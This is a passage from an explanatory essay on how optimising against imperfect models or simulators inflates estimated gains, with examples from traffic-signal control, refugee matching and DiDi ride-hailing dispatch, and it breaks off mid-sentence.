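The second row uses the 30-second cycle as the retuned plan, but a search guided only by the uniform-delay formula would have chosen 25 seconds. At that cycle length the formula gives a delay of 8.75 seconds and all the green time is used, which is when random arrivals add the most delay. The gain from retuning is still measured in the simulator, and if the simulator has other omissions, the second search can exploit those too.

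An omission can also hide an improvement. Suppose the city had started with a 30-second cycle. A simulator with random arrivals but switching that takes no time would show that shortening the cycle to 20 seconds saves 1.7 seconds. In reality, lengthening it to 48 seconds would save 14 seconds.

### Fifty-three papers

Anyone who knows traffic lights would notice the missing yellow light, but omissions are much harder to spot in the predictive models from the *Management Science* papers that Bastani and colleagues surveyed.

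The researchers' keyword search of the years 2015 to 2024 found 875 papers. GPT-5.2, a language model, screened the titles and abstracts using 39 examples the researchers had labelled by hand, and kept 111. The researchers read those in full and kept the 55 that fit a model to data, use it to optimise a decision, and report an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on a predictive model. Because the screening looked for abstracts that report a gain, that share describes papers reporting gains rather than the journal as a whole.

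In 35 of the 53 papers, the same fitted model both chose the policy and scored it. Most of the rest re-estimated a model of the same type. Many papers gave no justification for trusting the result. The most common justification was that the model predicts accurately (25 papers), followed by the stability of the estimates when the data change a little (19). Nine papers reported a confidence interval for the improvement, but none allowed for an optimiser having picked the policy. The survey shows that readers of these papers would have no way of telling whether a particular gain is real, but it doesn't show that any particular gain is false.

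### Why good models still mislead

Bastani and colleagues examine four reasons for trusting such estimates. The model may be accurate, stable and well calibrated. The historical data may come from random assignment. The model family may be rich enough to contain the true model. The researchers may have split the data and trained two models separately, one to choose the policy and one to score it.

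Let R(x, t) be the scoring model's error for a person with characteristics *x* who receives treatment *t*, meaning the predicted outcome minus the true average outcome. If π̂ is the chosen policy and the data are split, the estimate of its value is too high by

$$E_X\big[R(X, \hat\pi(X))\big]$$

on average. This is the model's average error over the decisions that the *new* policy makes. An accuracy test averages the error over the decisions that people made in the past. The second average can be tiny while the first is large, because an optimiser favours the rare cases in which the model is too optimistic.

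Their first example is the noiseless case mentioned earlier, with a single treatment whose level can range from 0 to 1. The outcome rises steadily with the level to a peak of 1 near the end of the range, then drops to zero. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the drop occupies only the last 1% of the range, the line's typical error is about 6% of the peak, which most people would call a good fit. Because the line keeps rising, the optimiser picks the maximum level, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is zero.

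The data are unlimited and spread evenly over all the levels, as in a perfect randomised trial. Splitting them doesn't help because both halves produce the same line. The junction behaves similarly if *t* is the number of light changes per hour, since switching faster reduces delay until the lost time uses up the green time.

A richer model would follow the bends in the data, but it would need *regularisation*, a penalty on complexity that stops it from fitting noise. The second example shows that regularisation alone can cause trouble. Refugees go to location A or location B, and in the past nearly all of them went to B. A refugee's outcome depends on one personal characteristic *x*, through a term *bx*, and the location makes no difference. The analyst's model includes both *x* and an interaction, *x* multiplied by an indicator for B. It could represent the truth exactly by giving *x* a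 coefficient of *b* and the interaction a coefficient of zero.

Because almost everyone went to B, the two terms are nearly identical in the data. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, so it gives each term *b*/2, the split with the smallest sum of squares. The model's predictions for B are right, but its predictions for A are *bx*/2 instead of *bx*, which is too high for anyone with a negative *x*. The optimiser sends exactly those people to A, and the model overstates the average outcome by about 0.2*b*, although no assignment could have helped anyone. A second model trained on separate data splits the coefficient in the same way, so it also predicts the false gain.

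Splitting the data works when the only problem is random noise, because the second sample doesn't repeat the luck of the first. It doesn't remove the simulator's error in these examples, because both samples share that error.

### A refugee programme that cannot work

Bastani and colleagues used their artificial refugee programme to test this at a realistic scale. They modelled it on a 2018 study in *Science*, in which Kirk Bansak, Jens Hainmueller and others proposed using machine learning to assign refugees to American cities where they are likely to find work. The artificial refugees have the ages, education levels and countries of origin that the original study reported, and chance assigns them to 43 locations in the original proportions. Refugee *i* in location *t* finds a job with probability

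$$\tfrac12 f_X(x_i) + \tfrac12 f_L(t),$$

where the first part depends only on the person and the second only on the place. When every location is full, the total number of expected jobs is the sum of the first part over all refugees plus the sum of the second over all places. Neither sum depends on who goes where. Swapping two refugees may help one of them, but it harms the other by the same amount.

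The researchers trained predictive models on data from 33,000 refugees, used them to find the best assignment for another 1,000, and repeated this 250 times. Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, produced the false gain of around 60%. The other two types they tried, a penalised logistic regression and a form of random forest, were less biased. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that these two are safer, because other versions of the simulation reversed the order.

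They also scored each assignment with models trained on resampled versions of the data, a check that Narges Ahani and colleagues had used in the other well-known refugee-matching study, from 2021. The logistic regression's bias was as large as before. The boosted trees' bias shrank but stayed large, and the random forest's mostly disappeared, although it had persisted in other set-ups.

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) avoids the predictive model. It uses only data on refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. The estimate is unbiased, but if all 43 locations were the same size, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would match. In the simulations, the estimates varied too widely to be very useful. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a moderate amount of data like this, because there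 are enough records for a model to look accurate and stable but too few for an unbiased estimate to reveal its errors.

None of this rules out real gains from the published algorithms. The standard method would report a large gain either way.

### The reply, with real refugees

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by reanalysing the data from their 2018 study. They kept the original predictions and assignments and changed only the scoring method. Besides inverse probability weighting (IPW), they used an augmented version (AIPW), which starts from the model's prediction and corrects it using the refugees whose actual placement matches the algorithm's assignment. AIPW remains trustworthy when the model is wrong, as long as the assignment probabilities are right. Among these refugees, 33.7% had actually found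 work.

| Method | Estimated gain, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model alone | 13.2 | Not given |
| IPW | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| AIPW | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| AIPW with location-specific weights | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

They then repeated the exercise with all of the agency's 2016 placements and a different type of model. The estimate was 8.4 points from the model alone, 8.5 from AIPW and 4.3 from IPW. Other variations, such as pooling the smallest locations or assigning refugees as they arrive, changed the estimates considerably, but all were above zero and most of the intervals excluded zero.

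Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results, a somewhat stronger claim than the numbers support. A true gain of five points, less than half the original estimate, would fit inside all three intervals in the table, and the many variations aren't independent confirmations because they reuse the same refugees. Matching would probably still help, and there is no sign of an illusory gain as large as the one in the artificial programme.

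Boosted trees produced a huge false gain in one study and apparently little or none in the other. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation protected their results. It pulls predictions towards the average, so a model may detect which refugees do well in which cities but underestimate by how much. In the ridge example, regularisation created a difference between locations that wasn't there. The two results are compatible because shrinking real differences makes the forecast cautious, whereas the artificial programme had no real differences, so any the model found were false. The two teams' models may also have differed in how strongly they shrank predictions. The direction of the bias depends on how much the right match really matters, which the model was meant to estimate.

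### Is this still the optimiser's curse?

Bastani and colleagues call all of this the winner's curse, including the straight-line example, which contains no randomness. Smith and Winkler, in *The optimizer's curse*, assumed unbiased estimates, but omitting a constraint biases some estimates from the start.

Their theorem needs less than it assumes, though. The proof in Ben-Haim's lecture notes passes through an inequality that involves no averaging. If *i\** is the option with the highest score and *m* the one that is truly best, then

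$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_m - \mu_m,$$

because *i\** has at least as high a score and at most as high a true value. The winner's error is always at least as large as the error of the truly best option. Unbiasedness matters only for showing that the right-hand side averages zero, and so only the best option's estimate has to be unbiased. A simulator that omits the minimum green time but is otherwise perfect scores the best legal plan exactly. Assuming that no illegal plan would do better than this one once the controller had overridden it, the right-hand side is zero and the tuned plan can't do better than its score. Selection also matters here in the same way as with noise, because the simulator is accurate for every legal plan and misleads the city only when the search picks an illegal one.

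The main counterargument is that the disappointment doesn't require selection. If the mayor had proposed the 20-second cycle on a whim, before anyone had run the simulator, it would still have scored 3.6 seconds and jammed the junction. In Smith and Winkler's example with three worthless options, by contrast, an option that somebody picks without looking at the scores is not disappointing on average.

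*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, separates the two cases under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. It treats the optimiser's curse as the "regressional" form, in which the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal throughout. In the "extremal" form, optimisation moves into a region where the relationship between measure and goal is different. The essay compares this distinction to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate. The 20-second cycle is an example of the extremal form, because longer cycles don't show when the junction will become unable to serve its traffic, unless one already knows about the lost time.

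The term "optimiser's curse" describes the result in both cases, but the two causes call for different checks. When the engineers rerun the winner with fresh random traffic, its score will usually fall if it was lucky, but will stay the same if it won by breaking a rule the simulator leaves out. The uniform-delay formula has no random traffic, so it would give the same 67% every time.

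## How much do traffic-signal controllers lose when real conditions are restored?

The junction calculation restored missing conditions by changing a formula. Researchers can restore a missing condition for a learned controller by training it in a simulator that omits the condition, then running it unchanged in one that includes it.

### What training simulators leave out

Signal engineers divide a junction's movements into *phases*, groups that get a green light together. In many training simulators, an agent can switch from any phase to any other at each decision. A street controller enforces a minimum green time and a clearance interval of yellow and all-red, and it often restricts the order of phases. American controllers arrange eight phases in two parallel sequences called rings, divided by a barrier. Both phases on one side of the barrier must end before any phase on the other side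 can begin (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*). Some signal programs allow only one sequence.

Commands may also take effect late, because many junctions show drivers a countdown before the light changes. A simulated agent can count every car on the approach, but real wire loops in the road cover at most about 35 metres and cameras about 60. Detectors also lose data. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-month study by Hutchins, Ihler and Smyth of 2,263 motorway detectors, in which a quarter reported no data and the rest missed 29% of their measurements on average.

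Pedestrians need time to cross, which a simulator without pedestrians doesn't account for. Road agencies care about emissions, safety and fairness as well as delay, but CityFlow, a simulator built for training signal agents, has no emission model.

Late commands and poor detectors are omitted constraints in the same sense as a minimum green time, because an agent whose commands take effect immediately could choose to wait 20 seconds, and an agent with perfect detectors could ignore some of those detectors.

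### Ten networks and a stand-in for the street

Al Rafi and colleagues built a benchmark that restores these conditions, apart from pedestrians, and measures how much performance controllers lose. They train controllers in CityFlow and run them in SUMO, another traffic simulator, which serves as the reference. The ten road networks come from Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China. There is a single junction and a larger network of 3 to 16 signals from each place.

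The two learned controllers are DQN (deep Q-network) and PressLight. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each possible phase and picks the phase with the highest estimate. PressLight builds on "pressure", the difference between the queues before and after a junction. They are compared with two controllers that don't learn: a timer that gives every phase 30 seconds, and MaxPressure, which always picks the phase with the highest pressure.

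The benchmark has 33 altered settings. Sixteen degrade the detectors, four delay commands by 20 to 60 seconds, five restrict the phase order, four change how drivers accelerate and brake, and four change the objective. The benchmark also tests 18 methods meant to reduce the losses, for a total of 3,760 runs. A run consists of one or more episodes, each simulating an hour of traffic.

Before restoring any real conditions, Al Rafi and colleagues calibrated the vehicles so that each learned controller had nearly the same average travel time in both simulators. The remaining differences range from 0.3 to 19 seconds. A tuned policy can have a small sim-to-real gap and still lose much of its gain over the timer. At the single Hangzhou junction, DQN's travel time is 114 seconds in both simulators, but the timer's is about 552 seconds in CityFlow and only 277 in SUMO. DQN's gain therefore falls from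 438 seconds to 163, even with no real conditions restored. Across the ten networks, this gain shrinks on seven and grows on three. Because the calibration covered only the learned controllers, Al Rafi and colleagues advise using the timer's SUMO figures, as the comparisons below do.

By that measure, DQN initially beats the timer on all ten networks, typically by about a third. The timer is a weak baseline, though, because it gives every phase 30 seconds and nobody has adjusted it to the traffic.

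### What each condition costs

The benchmark's appendix lists the increase in travel time for every network and setting. The table summarises the increases for DQN without any of the 18 methods.

| Restored condition | Cases | Median increase | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed commands | 40 | 466 s | 108–2,053 s |
| Short detection zones | 40 | 322 s | 4–2,373 s |
| Several detector faults together | 40 | 252 s | 14–1,723 s |
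| Noisy detectors | 40 | 102 s | 6–1,331 s |
| Different driving behaviour | 40 | 76 s | 14–2,069 s |
| Dead detectors | 40 | 69 s | 7–2,381 s |
| Restricted phase order | 20 | 61 s | 11–1,759 s |

Without any of these conditions, DQN's travel times in SUMO range from 36 seconds to about six minutes, so a median increase of 466 seconds exceeds even the longest of them. PressLight's median increases are similar, at 499 seconds for delayed commands and 59 seconds for restricted phase order.

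The ranges matter more than the medians to a city concerned with one particular junction, because every condition in the table brought at least one network close to a standstill. Congested networks usually lost the most. Bullhead City had the largest losses, and the quiet single junction in Ingolstadt had the smallest. The pattern is loose, though, since Tempe's single junction has the second-longest average travel time in simulation but some of the smallest losses.

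A controller can fail suddenly as driving conditions worsen. At Tempe's single junction, slightly slower drivers add 16 seconds to DQN's travel time and rain adds 24. Snow, which cuts acceleration to a fifth of normal, adds 1,036 seconds. In snow, DQN's travel time is 1,179 seconds, compared with 221 for the timer.

### Twenty seconds late

A delay hurts performance because the queue changes between the controller's decision and the change of the light. Suppose the controller makes a decision every 10 seconds and each command takes 20 seconds to take effect. It detects a queue on the side road and orders a green, which starts 20 seconds later. The queue then clears in 15 seconds. At the next decision, five seconds later, the controller orders a green for the main road, but that also takes 20 seconds, so the side road's light stays green for about 25 seconds with no cars.

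The losses are large enough to turn a gain into a big loss. These are average travel times in SUMO, in seconds:

| Network | Timer | DQN, no delay | Same DQN, 20 s delay | Delayed-Q, 20 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 signal | 198 | 151 | 516 | 167 |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 183 | 127 | 2,171 | 139 |
| Cologne, 1 signal | 114 | 55 | 188 | 58 |
| Ingolstadt, 1 signal | 54 | 36 | 138 | 46 |
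| Hangzhou, 1 signal | 277 | 114 | 356 | 327 |
| Tempe, 16 signals | 133 | 82 | 554 | 96 |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 194 | 145 | 847 | 197 |
| Cologne, 3 signals | 169 | 71 | 346 | 85 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 signals | 107 | 83 | 498 | 136 |
| Hangzhou, 16 signals | 559 | 359 | 1,070 | 622 |

With a 20-second delay, DQN goes from beating the fixed timer on every network to losing to it on all of them. At Bullhead City's single junction, only 112 cars get through in the hour, compared with about 1,370 when traffic flows normally. The benchmark did not run the timer with a delay, but a constant delay would only shift its fixed plan by 20 seconds, so the timer's figure should barely change.

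The last column comes close to the retuned gain. Delayed-Q learns to predict how the queues will change while earlier commands are waiting to take effect, and chooses its next command for the predicted traffic. It beats the timer on six of the ten networks, where it keeps 44% to 96% of the original gain. A similar method, PRLight, beats the timer on eight.

Training with the delay switched on is not enough by itself. Oblivious-Q is trained this way but bases each decision on the current queues alone, which is insufficient because they do not show which commands are already on their way. Its median increase across all the delay settings is 350 seconds. Delayed-Q's is 60 seconds, although it assumes a 20-second delay even when the true delay is 60 seconds.

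MaxPressure offers a rough test of how much of this loss is due to the optimiser's curse, because it is a simple rule that nobody selected for its simulated score. With a 20-second delay, its median increase is 307 seconds, compared with 404 for DQN. The comparison is loose because MaxPressure's two simulator scores were not calibrated to match, but it suggests that most of the increase comes from stale information, which would hurt any controller that responds to traffic. Tuning without the delay may have made the increase somewhat larger by favouring policies that depend on quick reactions.

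### Forbidden switches

The phase-order tests cover four networks, because only those from Tempe and Bullhead City come with real American signal plans. The mildest setting enforces minimum and maximum green times but allows any order. Three "barrier" settings forbid about 43% of switches, and the strictest allows a single fixed sequence. When a controller requests a forbidden switch, SUMO holds the current phase.

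Restricted order usually does less harm than delayed commands because an ignored command leaves a light green that may still be serving cars. The controller can send another command at its next decision, using up-to-date information, and the maximum green time forces a change if it keeps sending illegal commands. On the same four networks, the median increase is 695 seconds for delayed commands and 61 seconds for restricted order.

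Even so, a minute per trip can be the controller's whole advantage. The next table gives DQN's gain over the timer in SUMO before and after the strictest setting is applied. For the last column, Al Rafi and colleagues retrained the controller on randomly generated sets of order rules, a form of domain randomisation. They also added a "shield", which replaces any illegal request with the controller's highest-ranked legal phase.

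| Network | Any order allowed | Same policy, fixed order | Retrained, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 1 signal | 47 s | 0 s | 19 s |
| Bullhead City, 1 signal | 56 s | 5 s | 22 s |
| Tempe, 16 signals | 51 s | −2 s | 22 s |
| Bullhead City, 3 signals | 49 s | 4 s | 25 s |

When phases must run in a fixed order, the original policy does about as well as a timer that ignores traffic. At Tempe's single junction it makes 226 illegal requests in an hour, and the maximum green time forces 105 changes. Retraining recovers 39% to 51% of the original gain. Training on the actual rule might recover more, but some of the gain existed only because the agent could serve phases in any order.

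The barrier settings forbid fewer switches than a fixed sequence does, but they produced all five increases above 500 seconds. A fixed sequence may be safer because every forced change moves to the next phase, so every road eventually gets a green. Under the barrier rules, a controller whose requests keep failing could leave one road waiting indefinitely. MaxPressure's travel time stayed between 156 and 223 seconds in the same five cases. However, the timer also jammed at Tempe's single junction under all three barrier rules, presumably because its own order included a forbidden switch. An untuned controller can therefore jam too if it has no legal alternative.

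A shield supplies that alternative without retraining. Al Rafi and colleagues did not test a shield on the original DQN policy, so their results don't show how much of the recovery required new training.

### Why the largest loss is among the easiest to repair

Delayed commands cause the largest typical loss, and prediction removes most of it. Dead detectors cause one of the smallest losses, and in 17 of the 40 cases with DQN, all six repair methods did worse than leaving the controller unchanged.

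The difference probably depends on what information is still available to the controller. It can use its record of the commands it has sent to estimate what traffic they will meet, and it can look up the legal phase order. But the benchmark's failed detectors report zero cars, just as they would on an empty road, so the controller can't reliably reconstruct the queue. At Bullhead City's single junction, the loss is 50.6 seconds when each detector has a 5% or 20% chance of failing, and 2,380.9 seconds when the chance is 50% or 70%. The identical figures within each pair suggest that the outcome depends more on whether one or two crucial detectors fail than on how many fail.

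Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that the best methods tend to estimate what has changed instead of training a policy to be insensitive to it. For noisy and limited detectors, the method with the lowest median loss reconstructs the true reading and feeds it to the controller. But they also point out that domain randomisation does about as well as estimating drivers' new behaviour when that behaviour changes, and that, combined with the shield, it is the best method for restricted phase order.

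Domain randomisation can greatly reduce the loss at one junction and increase it at another, so a city would have to test it as carefully as the controller itself. When detectors cover only the last 100 metres of road, DQN loses 2,216 seconds at Bullhead City's single junction, and domain randomisation cuts that to 21. At the Ingolstadt junction, DQN loses 6 seconds under the same limit, and domain randomisation raises the loss to 124.

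### Goals other than delay

The four objective settings score controllers on goals they were not trained on. The benchmark reports regret in these settings because travel time is not the right measure. Regret is calculated relative to an "oracle", a policy trained directly in SUMO on the true objective.

Only some goals align with keeping queues short. At Bullhead City's single junction, DQN's penalty is 12% higher than the oracle's when emissions carry most of the weight, but 2.6 times the oracle's when safety does. Safety here means the number of near-collisions between a car and the one ahead, which SUMO can count but CityFlow can't.

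The fairness objective initially penalised differences in how many cars from each road had got through the junction. In gridlock those differences almost vanish because hardly anyone moves, so a policy that caused gridlock scored better than a fair one. Al Rafi and colleagues fixed this by adding a heavy penalty for waiting. The flaw was in the measure that was supposed to represent reality, so a reference simulator can also reward the wrong policy.

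### Selection inside the benchmark

Al Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation rules favour the repair methods. They evaluate each method in SUMO for up to 100 episodes and report the average of its five best checkpoints, or saved versions, but they run the unrepaired controller only once. If the scores of 100 checkpoints differed only by chance, the best five would average about two standard deviations better than a typical one. Any loss that remains despite this advantage is more convincing, but the reported results exaggerate how much the methods recover.

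That advantage can't explain Delayed-Q's success, because Oblivious-Q had it too and recovered far less. But a city could not easily copy the procedure, because a hundred episodes would mean a hundred hours of live traffic, some of it under bad policies.

The benchmark's main chart also shows the best method for each network and setting, chosen with hindsight. For DQN with noisy detectors, this gives a median loss of 19 seconds, compared with 30 seconds when the reconstruction method is used everywhere. The optimiser's curse applies here to the choice of method, and the benchmark paper describes the chart as an optimistic bound.

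For each network, Al Rafi and colleagues chose as their starting point a trained policy whose scores agreed in the two simulators. This makes it easier to attribute later losses to the restored condition, but it removes much of the ordinary disappointment that the benchmark might otherwise have measured. A policy chosen only for its high CityFlow score could well have a larger gap than 19 seconds.

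All the published runs use one random seed, so individual figures are not very reliable. At Bullhead City's single junction, the controller loses 2,053 seconds with a 20-second delay but only 728 with a 60-second delay, a pattern that is unlikely to hold in general. The medians are more reliable, and the two learned controllers agree to within a factor of two in 76% of cases after the best repair.

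Real junctions also have several of these problems at once. The benchmark restores one condition at a time, except in the settings that combine detector faults, and no setting includes pedestrians. A controller that compensates for a delay by predicting queues needs working detectors to locate them, so the combined loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses.

### Training under the rules from the start

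Kwesiga and colleagues prevent illegal requests by enforcing minimum greens, clearance times and the barrier during training. At each decision, their program works out which of eight pairs of phases are legal and gives the others such low scores that the agent never picks them. Their controller reduces average delay by 11–32%, depending on the movement, compared with optimised *actuated* control, in which detectors extend or end each green according to set rules. Actuated control is a more demanding baseline than a timer and closer to what many cities use.

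They also vary where drivers are going, which Sim2Signal holds constant. A controller trained on one pattern of trips did well on similar patterns but got worse when the pattern changed substantially. One trained on varied patterns beat actuated control even on very different trips. However, the junction is hypothetical, with SUMO's default drivers and no right turns. The agent also gets the vehicle count for every lane.

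*Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) starts from realistic sensing instead. The simulation uses hourly traffic volumes from a junction in Kuwait, and the controller relies on the kind of total counts that the country's roadside sensors already provide. The controller reduces average delay by 46% compared with fixed timings and by 34% compared with actuated control. These figures imply that actuated control alone would cut delay by about 18% compared with fixed timings, so a large part of the 46% reduction is available without any learning.

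The result held when traffic rose or fell by 15%, on weekends after training on weekdays, and across five random seeds. Agreement between seeds is good evidence against luck, but all five runs share the simulator's errors. Alsaqabi leaves communication delays and lost messages to future work, and delayed commands hurt performance most in Sim2Signal.

None of these three studies ran a controller on a street, so their simulated gains can't be compared with gains from deployment. Al Rafi and colleagues describe other projects that come closer, using detailed models of a particular site or connecting real signal hardware to a simulator. Those projects test a whole system at one location, so it is hard to tell which precaution helped. For comparison, Alsaqabi puts the travel-time savings from SCOOT and SCATS, two widely used adaptive systems that adjust timings from detector data, at up to 10–20%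 when engineers calibrate them properly.

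## How do simulated gains in ride-hailing compare with live trials?

Ride-hailing companies can try a new policy on real customers much more easily than a city can retime its traffic lights. The policy is a program that decides which driver to offer to which passenger, so engineers can switch it on for an hour and then off again. DiDi, a Chinese company that also operates in Brazil, has published several papers that report both a simulated gain and a live one.

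In ride-hailing, dispatch means matching waiting passengers with free drivers. Every two seconds, DiDi's system scores each passenger-driver pair that is close enough together. It then picks the set of pairs with the highest total score, using no driver or passenger twice. Most of the gains below are changes in gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of completed trips.

### Replaying old orders

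A replay simulator starts from a company's logs. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that replays five days of DiDi orders from each city. Every passenger appears at the recorded time and place with the recorded price, and drivers start from their recorded GPS positions. After that, events can differ from the logs because a new policy sends drivers to different places. The simulator estimates pickup times with DiDi's own routing service.

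The logs contain no outcomes for matches that were never made. If driver A took a passenger and the new policy would have sent driver B, nobody knows whether B would have accepted. The simulator therefore uses probabilities from a prediction model to draw at random whether the driver accepts, then whether the driver cancels, then whether the passenger cancels. If the match fails, the order returns to the queue for up to 180 seconds.

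Replay gives every policy the same passengers at the same moments, which removes some noise from the comparison, as common random numbers do. But it also keeps demand fixed, so passengers don't order again because a pickup was quick or delete the app after three cancellations. Drivers don't go home early when the policy keeps sending them on long, unpaid pickups. They also can't accept a better offer from a rival app, which Lyu and colleagues list among the simulator's omissions. Fixed demand can hide both the benefits of a good policy and the harm done by a bad one.

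Some dispatch simulators use synthetic markets instead of logged data. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026), which studies offering one ride to several drivers at once, uses 2,000 artificial situations. It draws each driver's probability of accepting and each ride's quality independently. Artificial situations can include cases that no log contains, but the modeller has to add any link between acceptance probability and ride quality, such as choosy drivers who accept only good rides.

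### What a live trial measures

In an A/B test, a company runs the new policy on part of its traffic and the existing policy on the rest. The difference between the two groups' results estimates the gain from deploying the new policy. The estimate can be badly wrong in ride-hailing because both groups share the same drivers.

Suppose 80 passengers want a ride, 60 drivers are free, and the company splits the passengers into two groups of 40. If both groups are under the old policy, 30 passengers in each get a ride. If one group is instead under a new policy that does nothing except serve that group first, all 40 of its passengers get a ride and only 20 of the others do. The group under the new policy takes twice as many trips as the other, although the city still has 60 trips. Statisticians call this *interference*. It can also hide a real gain, for example if the new policy frees drivers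 sooner and some of them pick up the other group's passengers.

DiDi often avoids this problem by alternating all traffic between the two policies. In the live test of *EXHOLD* (2026), a system that delays poor matches in the hope of better ones, the policies alternated every 30 minutes. Other DiDi tests have used periods of one or three hours. But the drivers' positions at the start of each period depend on the policy that ran before it. If the new policy leaves drivers in better places, the old policy performs better in the next period and the measured difference shrinks. Longer periods reduce this carry-over but allow fewer comparisons, since two weeks contain 672 half-hour periods but only 112 three-hour ones.

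A live result is therefore an estimate too, and it is hard to check because nobody can observe the same city on the same day under both policies. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (2026) compares designs for such tests using data from a ride-sharing company, but it has to make the comparison in a simulator fitted to that data. But a live trial uses real drivers and passengers, so it doesn't depend on a model of how they behave.

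### ProfiLLM: 4.02% simulated, 0.47% live

ProfiLLM, a system by Lyu and colleagues, uses a language model to write profiles of groups of similar drivers or passengers. One profile might describe commuters who cancel if they have to wait more than six minutes for a car. The system converts the profiles into numbers and feeds these to the model that predicts acceptances and cancellations.

The paper's abstract reports a GMV gain of up to 4.35% in simulation and 0.47% in a 14-day live test. The 4.35% comes from City C, which had the highest simulated gain of three cities, but the live test took place in City A. The deployed version's simulated gain in City A was 4.02%, so about an eighth of it appeared in the live test. The gain in completion rate shrank even more, from 6.03% in simulation to 0.33% in the live test.

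Lyu and colleagues' main explanation is that the simulator uses the same model to score matches and to decide their outcomes, "grading each policy on its own beliefs". Suppose an order could go to either of two drivers, each of whom would really accept half the time, but the model wrongly gives one a 60% chance of accepting and the other 40%. The new policy picks the first driver, and the simulator then makes that driver accept 60% of the time. A baseline that picks the nearer driver chooses each equally often, so its simulated acceptance rate is 50%. The new policy therefore raises acceptances by a fifth in the simulator, although the real rate would be 50% under either policy.

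This is the optimiser's curse in individual matches, and it repeats every two seconds. Bastani and colleagues found the same double use of one model in most of the papers they surveyed. Good calibration would prevent the false gain, because drivers predicted to accept 60% of the time would do so. However, DiDi can check calibration only on pairs that its dispatcher offered, and a new policy will choose different pairs.

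The researchers also blame conditions the simulator leaves out, including drivers who use several apps, sudden changes in demand, and other experiments running at the same time. Drivers with other offers could plausibly weaken the real effect. The other two explanations are less convincing, since those conditions affect both groups and should mostly add noise. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by David Holtz and Sinan Aral on interference as evidence that marketplace experiments are biased downward, but interference can also inflate a result, as it did with the 80 passengers.

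A change of baseline may explain much of the gap. The simulated gain is relative to a dispatcher that considers only pickup distance. Lyu and colleagues don't name the live control, but it was presumably DiDi's existing dispatcher, which already predicts acceptances and cancellations. In the City A simulation, an older method called TVal beat pickup distance by 2.24%. Compared with TVal, ProfiLLM's simulated gain would be

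$$\frac{1.0402}{1.0224} - 1 \approx 1.7\%.$$

If the existing dispatcher is about as good as TVal, the like-for-like gain shrinks from 1.7% in simulation to 0.47% in the live trial, a factor of less than four. The weaker baseline would then account for nearly two thirds of the original gap.

These results do not measure how much bias came from tuning. For each group, the language model wrote five candidate profiles and then tried to improve the best one. Every profile included simple rules for predicting outcomes, and the system kept the profile whose rules most improved predictions on past orders. Lyu and colleagues then trained a smaller model on these preferences and deployed it. The winning profiles' accuracy scores are probably too high, because each was chosen as the best of several noisy scores. But the search never selected for simulated GMV, so the 4.02% is not the best of many noisy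 GMV scores. The gap therefore suggests that the simulator overstates gains, rather than that tuning introduced selection bias.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a replay simulator preserves the direction of an effect and the ranking of methods but inflates the size of gains. The live test supports the claim about direction, since GMV and completions rose and cancellations fell. It can't confirm the ranking, because only one method went live.

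### GenMatch: a live gain nine times as large

Lyu and colleagues describe this inflation as characteristic of replay-based ride-hailing simulators. Two months later, *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with their paper, reported the opposite pattern. *GenMatch* replaced DiDi's separate prediction, scoring and matching steps with a single model that picks one driver–passenger pair at a time, then removes every other pair involving the same driver or passenger.

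The full method was tested in City III, both in a replay simulator and in a 14-day live trial with one-hour periods. Both tests used DiDi's deployed dispatcher as the baseline, so the results are directly comparable. A partial version, which uses the new model's predictions but keeps the old scoring and matching, was also tested.

| Change from the deployed dispatcher, City III | Full, simulated | Full, live | Partial, simulated | Partial, live |
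|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders answered by a driver | +0.83% | +3.18% | +0.46% | +0.88% |
| Orders completed | +1.17% | +5.37% | +0.67% | +2.31% |
| Average pickup time | −0.23% | −2.20% | −0.58% | −7.08% |
| GMV | +0.55% | +4.89% | +0.24% | +2.35% |

All eight live improvements are larger than the simulated ones, and both GMV gains are nine to ten times as large. The simulator ranked the two versions correctly on every measure. Liu and colleagues say that the offline improvement transfers to live traffic, but they don't explain why it is so much larger there.

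The simulator's fixed demand is an unlikely explanation. Passengers who liked the new service might order more often, but the two policies alternated hourly, so most of their extra orders over the following days would be split between both. The simulator may instead limit how much one good match leads to others. It replays recorded driver states and possible pairs as well as orders, though it updates them according to the policy's decisions. A driver who finishes early because of a better match may create fewer new opportunities there than on the street.

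Chance may also have contributed. City III completes only about 5,900 trips a day. The live gains are statistically significant, so a true effect of zero is unlikely, but that does not make the 4.89% figure precise. The simulated gain's standard deviation of just 0.03 points measures only the variation between five runs, not the error from a misspecified simulator.

Liu and colleagues used simulated results to choose the model's size and one of its training settings. Selecting on these scores would tend to make the simulated gain too high. The gain was instead too low, so other factors must have outweighed this effect.

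### A dispatcher tuned in its simulator

An older DiDi system comes closer to the tuning loop described at the start. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, trained a dispatcher to learn how valuable it is to have a driver in each part of a city. The score for sending a driver to a passenger is roughly

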